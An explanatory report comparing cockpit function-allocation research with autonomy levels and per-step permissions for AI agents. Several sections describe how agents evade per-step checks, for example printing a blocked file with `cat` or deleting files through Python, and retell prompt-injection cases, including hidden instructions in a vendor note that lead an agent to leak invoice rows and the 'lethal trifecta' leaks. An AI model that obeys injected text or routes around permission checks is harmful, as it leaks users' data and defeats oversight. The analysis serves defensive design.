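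- **Mostly manual:** the pilot sets the targets for heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot holds them.

In each of these, the pilot also had to extend the flaps and landing gear, go through checklists and do other tasks the automation could not.

The team ran each division through a normal descent and three kinds of disturbance: a late clearance to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. Each disturbance had three variants. The team also varied how the pilot worked. An "opportunistic" pilot made only the most essential checks, a "tactical" pilot made routine checks at regular intervals, and a "strategic" pilot tried to anticipate what would come next. The pilot could handle at most 3, 7 or 50 actions at a time, and 50 was effectively unlimited. The combinations made 360 simulated flights.

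The team assessed each division on eight points: workload, coherence of roles, mismatches between responsibility and authority, interruptions, use of the automation outside its limits, fit with the pilot's way of working, predictability of the work, and flight performance. The top two rows of the table come from the written division of work alone, and the other rows come from the simulated flights.

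| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Functions that belong entirely to one agent | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions the automation performs but the pilot is responsible for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pilot actions per flight, with unlimited capacity | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Interruptions of the pilot's procedures per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
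| Seconds more than 400 feet off the planned descent, after a late clearance | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

The mixed division gave the pilot the most to do, although it automated one more function than the mostly manual one. The pilot had to set the altitude and speed targets, as in manual flight, and also monitor the computer's handling of the route, as in automated flight. The team could have listed these duties without a simulation, but the totals depended on how often each came up during a descent.

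The most automated division required fewer actions than the mostly manual one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in the total time the pilot's actions took. Automation had mainly replaced setting targets with monitoring. When the team limited the pilot to three actions at a time, the pilot put off monitoring first, which the automated divisions relied on most. But the team had built in that priority, so the result follows from an assumption about pilots rather than from observing them.

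No division was best on every measure. The mostly manual division had the clearest roles and no mismatches of responsibility, but its automation interrupted the pilot's procedures about five times as often as in the two more automated divisions. The likely cause was a message the automation displayed when the aircraft flew 10 knots above the planned descent speed, which happened more often when the pilot managed the speed. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), a journal article that continues the flight deck example, recommends examining the measures together because improving one may worsen another.

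The ranking also depended on what happened during the flight. Air traffic restrictions required the aircraft to be at or below certain altitudes by certain points. After a late clearance, the aircraft broke more of these restrictions under the two more automated divisions. The flight computer had a programmed limit on its rate of descent, lower than the aircraft could achieve, and the simulated pilot did not notice it. A pilot who set the rate directly could descend faster. In the tailwind the order was reversed, because the computer corrected for the wind continuously and the pilot only at intervals. Over all the flights together, the number of broken restrictions showed no pattern by division, so the overall average hid these differences.

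Since no human pilots took part, the simulation shows how such problems can arise but not how often. The modellers had to write the pilot's responses in advance, so they could not easily represent a situation that would completely surprise a pilot. The simulated pilot also kept to one way of working for a whole flight and never forgot a postponed task. Johnson recommended comparing the results with those of real pilots in a simulator. The report's significance tests should also be read cautiously, because they describe variation among conditions the team chose, not among pilots.

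In the mostly manual division, the strategic pilot, who checked the aircraft's path most often, broke more restrictions in the tailwind than the less careful pilots did. The team's likely explanation was that the wind brought the aircraft to its assigned altitude early, where it correctly levelled off and waited for the controller's next instruction. That instruction came at the time set for a flight without wind, when the aircraft was already too close to the next restriction to descend in time. The pilot was capable of every action involved and had the authority to take it. The flight still broke the restriction because the pilot's and controller's actions, though each correct, were badly timed relative to each other.

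## How are autonomy levels set for AI agents today?

Current schemes set autonomy levels at very different scales. Some assign one level to a whole agent or application, while a coding agent's harness decides on one tool call at a time. A level for a whole agent applies to every sequence of actions the agent might take, but does not necessarily limit any of them.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer has designed it to work without its user. They name their five levels after the user's role. In their running example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The same model with the same tools handles the request at every level.

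| Level | User's role | What the agent does in the example | Controls the user must have |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user runs the project | Control of the plan; a request or approval before the agent acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then does its share of the work | Power to take over; a shared view of progress |
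| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks which literature to explore | Ways to give detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approval of consequential actions; a say in which actions need it |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | An emergency off switch |

The level applies to the whole agent in a particular environment and describes how the user takes part from start to finish. At level 3, the user reviews the plan before work begins and can later pause the agent or have it redo steps. At level 4, the agent shows its plan but does not wait for comments, so the user decides only on individual actions. As the levels rise, users therefore lose their say over the sequence before their say over individual steps. Feng and colleagues warn that at level 5, simple errors can compound over several steps when nobody intervenes.

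They also propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit evaluator, would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that can change a database, the agent would need a new certificate. The certificate would therefore cover the agent's set of tools, but not the order in which it uses them.

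To find an agent's level, an evaluator would run it without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent's success rate passed a threshold. This test does not fully separate autonomy from capability, since an agent may need help because it cannot do the task alone or because its developer made it ask. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) does not try to separate the two and defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Under that definition, a capable agent remains autonomous even if its developer makes it ask before every action.

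### The OECD's degrees of action autonomy

The OECD (2021), an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, grades the action autonomy of AI systems of all kinds as none (human support), low (human in the loop), medium (human on the loop) or high (human out of the loop). In the usual sense of these terms, a person in the loop approves an action before it happens, and a person on the loop watches and can step in.

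OECD (2022) rates a credit-scoring system as having medium autonomy, with a person on the loop. The rating covers the whole system and sets no limit on a series of actions. A single rating suits credit scoring fairly well because the system makes the same kind of forecast each time. OECD cautions that for a general-purpose system, nearly every entry in the classification depends on the application.

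OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) again describes four levels of action autonomy, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is and the gaps no one admits*. OECD's article about the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, presents classifying agents by autonomy level as a possible next step.

### Allowed autonomy and capability

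In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues describe a framework from ExxonMobil, where they work. It has one scale (C1 to C5) for what an application can do and another (A1 to A5) for what the organisation allows it to do. They compare this to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask for approval.

Capability sets the upper limit, so an application at C4 can be allowed A4 at most. Reviewers then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the application.

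| Allowed level | What the agent may do | Scope |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A1 | Carry out a bounded task when a person calls it | One task |
| A2 | Give advice, which people act on | Decision support |
| A3 | Carry out several steps under supervision | Workflow |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of individual actions | System |
| A5 | Make and carry out decisions within a policy | Organisation |

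At A3, the framework explicitly covers a sequence of actions, but its conditions still apply to each action separately. Each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or a way to limit the damage. The framework adds no condition for the workflow's combined result.

One of ExxonMobil's deployed systems repairs gaps in drilling data. A supervisor agent passes requests to other agents, which find the gaps, diagnose the cause from logs and start jobs to fill them. Each agent is at C3 on its own, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because it can break down a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" and coordinate the work. They argue that reviewers should always assess such systems as a whole. ExxonMobil allows this system only A3, with a person approving consequential actions. The developers also keep each agent's reasoning to about three or four steps and cap the number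 of loops, which limits the length of a sequence regardless of which steps it contains.

Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly by arguing that the repairs are reversible. But they also warn that an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data pipelines and silently lower data quality. Reversing the job would not by itself undo what those pipelines had already done with the bad data, so a sequence of actions can be hard to undo even if the agent's own step is reversible.

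The other deployed system helps oilfield engineers, who review about 20,000 reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company allows only A2, partly because nobody can fix a mistake in equipment size once the equipment is down the well. These cases show that a large company can use the framework, but not that it prevents accidents. The company has yet to study how consistently reviewers assign the levels.

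### Autonomy as one part of an agent's authority

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates autonomy from permission more completely. It divides an agent's authority into eleven parts, including the autonomy level, the actions the agent may take, the resources it may use, value limits, approval requirements and an expiry time. The autonomy levels run from A0 to A4 and are unrelated to ExxonMobil's. An agent can therefore have a high autonomy level and still lack permission for a particular action.

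Suppose a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000. The system can still hold an $8,000 order until the agent obtains compliance clearance for it. If someone withdraws the clearance, the system can refuse the order without changing the agent's general authority.

That authority can also change during a task. The person responsible for the agent sets its maximum authority, and evidence such as test results determines how much of it the agent has. For example, if a trading agent's market becomes more volatile than it was in the tests, the evidence may no longer apply, and the agent may have to stop trading and only make recommendations.

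Each change in authority creates a new version number. If the system approved an order under version 41 and the order is still in a queue when version 42 takes effect, a final check rejects it. This deals with approvals that go out of date before the agent uses them, one problem that arises only over several steps.

A limit of $10,000 per order does not stop an agent from placing ten orders of $8,000. The scheme allows a limit on the total position, but someone has to write it. The scheme can also reduce an agent's authority after a pattern of behaviour, such as repeated contradictory decisions. Shajari leaves to future work the case where several agents take actions that are individually authorised but together cause harm. So far the only tests have used a prototype with a simulated broker.

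### Default settings of coding agents

Coding agents apply limits much closer to the individual step. Zhong and colleagues compared three safeguards in six harnesses. A policy on built-in tools covers the harness's own functions for reading and changing files. A command filter checks the text of shell commands against a list of patterns. A sandbox restricts which files a running command can reach.

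| Harness | Built-in tools, inside the project | Built-in tools, outside the project | Default command rules | Sandbox |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, deny writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Deny | 75 | Optional |
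| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Deny | 122 | Optional |

No harness is the strictest on every measure. Gemini CLI keeps its built-in tools inside the project but leaves the sandbox off by default. Codex CLI turns the sandbox on but lets the agent edit project files freely. As with cockpit automation, these combinations can't be ranked on a single scale. Defaults can also change quickly. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so a classifier now makes many of the decisions listed in the table as the user's.

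Tool policies and command filters both check one call at a time, and an action blocked in one form may still be possible in another. A harness may stop its file-reading tool from opening a file, but that policy does not cover the shell, where the command `cat` can print the same file. A filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` may miss a Python function that deletes files.

A sandbox applies the same boundary to every command. As long as it works, no combination of sandboxed commands can change a file outside the boundary, but the agent can still damage files inside it. The boundary is weaker for entries marked "with fallback" in the table. When a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside, and if the user accepts, that command runs without the boundary.

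### Approval points on other platforms

Other agent platforms let people do more than approve or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can request confirmation or return control to a person, who can change the action's details or supply missing context. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a person can approve, edit or reject a tool call. Both arrangements still deal with one action at a time.

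Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, refused some high-risk tasks, and required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email. An attentive user watching a series of actions could notice a worrying pattern even if each action looked harmless.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to set checkpoints for human approval, with four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. An irreversible action is often recognisable on its own, but unusual behaviour may become apparent only over several actions.

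People cannot approve every action in a long chain, and Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. That saves reviewers' time, but if the software rates each action separately, a series of low-impact actions may never reach a reviewer.

### The case for levels

Feng and colleagues see the main advantage of levels as making autonomy a deliberate choice. A developer can make a highly capable agent consult its user regularly, or let a weaker one work alone on a narrow task. A better model therefore does not by itself justify less oversight. ExxonMobil's separate scales have a similar benefit, since the company can move an application from A2 to A3, or back, without reassessing its capability.

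Organisations can also use levels to assign responsibility. Zheng and colleagues tie each allowed level to the accountability an organisation is willing to accept. At A1, the person who called the agent corrects its mistakes. At A4, failures come mainly from the goals and limits people set beforehand, and at A5 the organisation that delegated the decisions is accountable for them. This partly answers the objection about responsibility that Kaber noted in 2018.

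The third argument is practical. ExxonMobil's reviews involve lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers, so they need a few levels that everyone understands. Informal labels such as "eyes on" for A3 and "mind off" for A5 help make the levels clear. The company could also add the levels to a review process it had already used for two years.

An agent's autonomy level is a poor substitute for a risk assessment. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents that can earn money, one entirely alone (level 5) and the other with a single approval from the user (level 4). If the user simply gives that approval, the two agents pose similar risks.

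### Limits on workflows and on single actions

| Scheme | Unit | Limits on single actions | Limits on a sequence |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Feng and colleagues | Whole agent | Approval at levels 1 and 4 | User control or review of the plan at levels 1 to 3 |
| OECD | Whole system | Depend on the person's role | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | Application | Approval, reversal or mitigation at A3 | Fixed limits on the workflow at A4; a loop cap in one system |
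| Shajari | An agent's authority | Permissions, value limits and approvals | Expiry; limits on totals, if someone writes them |
| Tool policies and command filters | One call | Allow, ask or deny | None |
| Sandboxes | All sandboxed commands | File access | The same boundary throughout |

The limits in the last column control different things. Reviewing a plan helps if the agent follows it, but an agent chooses many of its steps only after seeing earlier results. A loop cap stops a long sequence but not a short harmful one. A limit on totals works for things software can add up, such as money or deleted files, but it is harder to write one for the combined effect of reading a private document, summarising it and sending the summary to someone else.

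## Do the objections apply to permissions for AI agents?

The settings that govern coding agents apply mostly to single actions. Human factors researchers spent decades criticising a similar habit of dividing work piece by piece. Concluding from their criticism that per-step permission must fail when an agent chains many actions requires a further premise, which the criticism doesn't supply.

### The argument and its missing premise

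Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. When designers divide a job into parts and settle each part separately, they miss how the parts affect one another and the people involved.
2. Per-step permission divides an agent's task into steps and settles each step separately.
3. **(Missing from the critique)** Steps that are acceptable one by one can produce an unacceptable outcome that the permission rule cannot detect.
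4. Nobody else notices the outcome in time to prevent it.

Per-step permissions can allow a serious outcome even when every rule is sensible and the harness enforces all of them correctly.

Human factors researchers argued at length for premise 1, and premise 2 describes how a harness works. Bainbridge's account of how poorly people monitor machines gives some support to premise 4. Premise 3 does not follow from any of this, because a designer who overlooks how two functions interact may cause extra work, confusion, or no problem at all.

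The critique comes closest to the missing premise in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, where Feigh and Pritchett distinguish a person's ability to perform each function from the ability to perform the whole set. But their overloaded flight crew fails because it cannot do everything at once, whereas an agent that reads a confidential file, summarises it and posts the summary causes harm by completing every step. The simulated descent into Los Angeles is more similar to the agent's case, since the aircraft broke an altitude restriction after a series of correct actions. Even there, a simple altitude check would have revealed the breach as it happened.

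Computer security does supply the third premise. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that a sequence of individually permitted actions can violate a policy that covers the whole task. Their proofs build on older results about security properties and about what a monitor can enforce, and don't rely on how work is divided between people and machines. If their argument is correct, the premise holds even if the critics of function allocation were wrong. Evidence about pilots and plant operators could not support the premise if the argument failed.

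### Unit, context and coordination

Some of the critics' objections still apply to per-step permissions. One was that an autonomy level means little unless the designer also states the task. A permission to run `npm test` has the same problem, because it doesn't specify what the agent is trying to achieve. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which describes patterns for sharing work with AI, makes the related point that handing over one part of a job makes that part more efficient but makes it fit less well with the whole. The suggested remedy is to review the output against the goal of the whole task. That works for a draft report, but the review comes too late if the agent has already sent an email during one of the steps.

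Choosing a larger unit also has a drawback. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one call. The plan may correctly say "send the report to the client" while the call contains the wrong address. *Function allocation in complex systems* calls for moving from decisions about tasks to designing the whole work system with the people who commission, build and use it. For an agent, that might mean deciding which accounts and data it can reach before writing rules for its steps, though those rules would still be necessary.

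The objection about context applies more directly. Critics said that a machine's autonomy depends on the conditions around it, and *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives a precise version of this for agents. The harm in a piece of text, such as a defamatory sentence, depends on the text alone, but the harm in an action depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user granted and on where the instruction came from, neither of which is in the agent's output. An action is over-privileged when auth(*a*) ⊈ *A*, meaning that some of the authority it uses, auth(*a*), lies outside what the user granted, *A*. The source of the instruction matters because a command to delete the folder `build` may carry out the user's request for a clean rebuild or an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. The text of the command is the same in both cases, so a filter that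 reads only the text must treat them alike.

Developers have partly answered this objection with automatic permission checkers, such as the classifier in Claude Code. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), such a checker judges a proposed action by the user's request and relevant context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to avoid fixed autonomy levels and to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. These measures make permission more sensitive to circumstances, but they don't establish the missing premise. A checker can correctly find that each of fifty actions is within the user's authority even if no one has assessed their combined effect.

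Coordination is the third objection that partly applies to agent permissions. An approval prompt that shows only a command leaves out the reasons and confidence that Johnson and colleagues thought an approver needs. Errors can also get through even when each agent has a suitable role. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) note in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that a "critic" agent in a research system may find a problem but have no authority to stop the work.

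This objection is strongest where people and machines work together continuously. But a sequence of actions can also go wrong without poor coordination. A coding agent that runs alone overnight has no human partner to coordinate with, yet its permitted steps might still combine badly.

### What happens to the person

The substitution objection, which Dekker and Woods pressed hardest, is that automation changes the work left to people, and it applies well to approval prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of work that developers take on when they use software agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Developers could set limits but felt they had little control over how an agent worked. One said that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went "on a tangent".

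Aviation research helps explain why this work persists as the agent does more. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, simulated three aircraft approaching Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They tested 25 arrangements, combining five ways of assigning the work with five ways of assigning responsibility for its outcome. Whenever one party performed an action that another was responsible for, the simulation gave the responsible party an additional monitoring action. The total demands on each party depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it did.

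The simulated crews and controller made no errors, and the monitoring actions were only placeholders, so the results show how much checking a division of work creates, but not how well people do that checking. Similarly, when a programmer remains responsible for an agent's edits, letting the agent make more of them saves typing but gives the programmer more to check.

A deny rule that software enforces does not depend on a person staying attentive or in practice. The harness checks the thousandth call against the rule the same way it checked the first. The substitution objection hardly applies to such rules, except that a person has to write them and may write them badly.

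Automatic checkers fall between a fixed rule and a human reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, contrasts asking the user, which is a heavy burden, with enforcement by a language model, which has low transparency and accountability. Replacing the person with a model avoids human fatigue, but the model can make its own mistakes, and its decisions are hard to inspect.

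Function allocation research does include a claim about how separate decisions accumulate, but it concerns human skill. Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, propose judging a division of work partly by what people can still do when the AI is unavailable. They warn that delegations that are each efficient can together leave too few people able to supervise the systems or recover from failures. That loss could occur at a company whose agents never caused a harmful outcome, and an agent could leak a file on its first day, before anyone's skills had declined.

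### Poor guidance and unsafe permissions

Jamieson and Skraaning object that levels predict operators' behaviour poorly. That is a problem for designers, but a permission can work without predicting anyone's behaviour. A rule that blocks all commands to the production server does so whether or not its author understands how programmers will react.

The objection matters when an organisation treats the level as evidence of safety. Suppose a company gives an agent a "supervised" level and assumes that supervisors will catch its mistakes, although the label does not show that they will. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether they can recover from an error. Those measurements could show that a permission is unsafe in use, which the general criticism of levels cannot show.

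### Dividing work and granting authority

Beyond the individual objections, function allocation and agent permission differ in what they decide and in the conditions under which they operate.

| | Function allocation | Per-step permission |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| What it decides | Who does a piece of work | Whether an agent may take an action |
| When the parts become known | Designers list the functions in advance | The agent chooses steps during the task |
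| Pace | The physical process largely sets it | The agent can act faster than people can review |
| Records | Often incomplete | The harness can record and check every tool call |

The two fields use the word "authority" differently. Ijtsma and colleagues use it to mean the requirement to execute a task, so a crew with authority over speed has to control the speed. An allow rule for `npm test` lets the agent run the command but doesn't require it to.

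Assigning work to an agent also doesn't settle what it is authorized to do. Shajari distinguishes between what an agent can technically do, the role someone gives it and what it has authority to do. A language model given the role of research analyst may still be able to construct a financial order and request its execution. The role, like any other instruction in a prompt, does not set an enforceable boundary.

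*AuthorityLens* (2026) traces the problem of permissions to 1970s computer security work on how to give a participant enough authority to act without concentrating too much in one place. This problem raises different questions from those about skill or workload. If an action needs the agreement of both an agent and a reviewer, the designer has divided authority between them. If an agent starts a second agent with the same permissions, authority may not be divided, because either agent may be able to act alone.

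Human factors researchers did give authority some consideration. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguished self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage on its own, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA restricted its early Mars rovers more than their abilities required because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious, and a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues called this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, in which a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify.

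This part of the critique deals most directly with permission, but it compares freedom with competence. The agent that reads, summarises and posts a confidential file may be fully competent at all three tasks. Its designer made a different mistake by permitting a combination of actions that nobody wanted.

Such combinations are harder to find when there is no advance list of the possibilities. Ijtsma and colleagues grouped the work of an aircraft's approach into eight blocks, such as speed control and management of the vertical route. If each block can go either to the aircraft or to the ground, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible divisions, and a computer could simulate them all. An agent with 20 tools can make 20¹⁰ different sequences of ten calls, about ten trillion, even ignoring differences between calls to the same tool. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans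 Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences and failures before it runs.

Speed makes the human reviewer's job harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents may act at superhuman speed and scale, and that several may interact at once. An emergency stop or a rollback may then not help, particularly after an irreversible action. Human factors researchers have studied a similar problem, but with machines that gave people more time.

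The comparison with older systems is also weaker because cockpits and control rooms often had no single point through which every human and machine action passed. An agent's harness handles each tool call before it runs, so it can keep a complete list of calls and compare each new one with those already made. It could then stop a bad combination as it forms, even one the designer did not foresee, provided someone can state what to look for.

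### The case for transfer

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, come closest to using human factors research to show that step-by-step control fails. They begin with Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a person plans the work, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, and more automation makes it harder.

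Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests. If the leader approved every action, there would be little point in having the agent. If she only looked at overall patterns occasionally, she might not notice a harmful one until the damage was done. Messages that are each low-stakes could together have severe consequences.

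Baum and colleagues also explain how individually good actions can fail to serve a larger purpose. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every reason to brake, merge or give way and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Someone who judged each manoeuvre separately could approve them all and miss this failure. The car is a better parallel to an agent's trajectory than an overloaded pilot, because it can fail to follow the plan without getting any single manoeuvre wrong.

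Baum and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Sheridan's framework "translates only imperfectly" to agents. It was meant for physical systems with clear ground truth. An altimeter can show whether an aircraft is at 10,000 feet, but no instrument can measure whether a month of polite refusals has harmed a research group's reputation. More importantly for the argument, Baum and colleagues treat the severe cumulative consequences as part of the problem to be solved rather than deriving them from supervisory control, so supervisory control does not supply the missing premise even in this version.

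They propose that the leader still set permissions by specifying rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then revise these after inspecting its work. Mitchell and colleagues, who apply Bainbridge's argument to agents, still recommend approval before consequential actions and limits on what an agent may do alone. They also recommend reviewing related actions as a batch, so that a person gives permission for a group of actions instead of each one.

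### The case against

The best reply is that a permission can block an action even if it divides work badly between the user and the agent. For example, a sandbox with no network connection stops an agent from uploading a file, whatever combination of commands the agent runs inside it. This holds even if the user loses skill, lacks context and finds the arrangement frustrating.

This reply supports boundaries that hold for the whole task better than it supports rules for single steps. If the agent can both read private files and send messages, a rule that checks each call in isolation provides no comparable guarantee. This difference depends on what information the agent can move and what the rule examines, and has little to do with whether a person or a machine is better at reading files.

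The human factors critique therefore gives designers a good reason to look for problems between steps, and it casts doubt on human approval as the remedy. It does not prove that those problems exist or that a better check would miss them. Nor is it a complete argument against per-step permission, because it concerns how people work with machines rather than what access rules can enforce.

### What needs separate support

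A critic must first show how permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a secret and allowed to send a message could disclose the secret in that message. The result must also violate something the user or organisation cares about. Otherwise a critic could call any unwelcome result a failure of permission.

How much a check can detect is a separate question. If a rule looks only at the current call, adding a record of earlier calls may be enough to expose the problem, as a running total does for a trading agent's orders. Pandey and colleagues argue that some violations are undetectable by any check that watches a single run, unless the check also raises false alarms. Such a limit would affect far more than today's simple command filters. Establishing it requires a proof about information, which experiments on operators cannot provide.

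Evidence about reviewers is needed because a person might notice what the software misses. Human factors research offers predictions but no direct test. A useful study would give reviewers both single harmful steps and harmful sequences of harmless-looking steps, and count how many of each they stop. It would also have to let reviewers inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation. According to Zheng, Pan and Lan, approval is substantive only if reviewers can do all three. A reviewer who sees one command at a time and can answer only yes or no may miss a harmful sequence however carefully they read.

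## How can permitted steps add up to a forbidden outcome?

An agent can reach a forbidden outcome through permitted steps in at least three ways. It can combine steps, so that a later step passes on something an earlier one produced. It can repeat a step until the total becomes too large. Or it can change its surroundings, so a step that would have been harmless at the start of the task does damage later. A long run with one step that is harmful in itself is a different problem, because a good rule for single steps could stop that step.

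### Combination

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". While doing this, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions from an attacker. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

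| Step | What a rule for that step can check | Answer |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Read the invoices and the vendor's note | The agent may read both | Allow |
| Copy invoice rows into `report.csv` | The agent may write working files | Allow |
| Send `report.csv` to the auditor | The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved | Allow |

If the user approves, the auditor receives data that the user said not to send. The user had restricted what the agent could send but not what it could write to a working file, so copying the data into the file broke no restriction. Sending the file breaks one, but only because the agent copied that data into it.

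Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if it is evident from the proposed call and its arguments, as when an agent tries to pay a prohibited recipient. A violation is cumulative if a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the proposed call to earlier events, or to the files and data it depends on. Despite the name, a cumulative violation need not involve a running total. An approval prompt that highlights the recipient helps a reviewer catch the prohibited payment, but not the violation involving the invoices, because the auditor is the right recipient.

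Whether the violation is local depends on what the check examines. If the agent had pasted the rows into the body of the message, they would have been among the call's arguments and the violation would have been local. With an attachment, the arguments contain only a file name, though a reviewer who opened `report.csv` would still see rows instead of totals. Opening the file wouldn't help if it contained a single figure calculated from confidential data, because that figure would look like any other and only its history would show where it came from.

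The attacker caused the agent to copy the rows, but permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden outcome without an attacker. An agent that misunderstood "summary totals" could produce the same file by mistake. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) deals specifically with cases without an attacker, in which every part of an automated process does its own job correctly but the process as a whole still breaks a policy.

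Attackers exploit combinations of permitted steps in practice. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions in the content they read, so an attacker's text can direct the agent to fetch the data and send it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness. The vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out.

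One of these products was a connector that links agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It could read private code and public issue reports, which anyone can file, and it could propose code changes that could leak the private code. A user who allows or denies the whole connector therefore allows or denies all three abilities with one setting.

Rules that check single steps would catch some of these attacks. Willison imagines an email telling an assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages to a stranger. A rule that limits recipients would block that as a local violation. The violation is cumulative only if the rules permit the destination, as with the auditor's address.

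### Two harmless capabilities and a forbidden one

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models mathematically how capabilities combine. The model consists of capabilities, such as searching for flights, and rules about what they make possible. Each rule has prerequisites and results, and the results become available only when all the prerequisites are present. The forbidden capabilities form the set *F*.

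The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything reachable from *A*. To compute it, start with *A*, add the results of every rule whose prerequisites are all in the set, and repeat until nothing new appears. The set *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*.

Spera's proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule, under which *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. Only *f* is forbidden. Applied to the invoices, *u*₁ could be reading the rows, *u*₂ sending files to the auditor, and *f* giving the auditor the rows. The closures are:

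- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, because the rule also needs *u*₂.
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, because the rule also needs *u*₁.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, because both prerequisites are present and the rule adds *f*.

So {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are each safe, but their union is not. This proves Spera's theorem that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe set. The joint prerequisite is essential because, if every rule had a single prerequisite, anything reachable from *u*₁ and *u*₂ together would already be reachable from one of them alone.

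The counterexample is very small, and Spera grants that the phenomenon had long been known. Logicians and computer scientists had found the same structure in older formal systems, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine capabilities to gain privileges. The theorem is useful here because it states exactly what checking capabilities separately cannot guarantee. Spera describes two agents that pool their capabilities, but the point also applies to one agent that gains permissions over time. For example, a programmer might save a rule on Monday that allows an agent to read customer files, and another on Tuesday that allows it to send messages. The agent can then do both, although no approval prompt showed the combination.

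The theorem concerns what an agent can reach. In the invoice example, *f* is in the closure before the agent takes its first step, because the agent needs the rows to calculate the totals and the sending tool to deliver them. By this test, the agent is unsafe even on a run in which it sends only the totals. Removing either capability would make it safe but useless for the task. Willison's advice to avoid combining all three ingredients is a similar remedy, and it works only where the job can be done with two.

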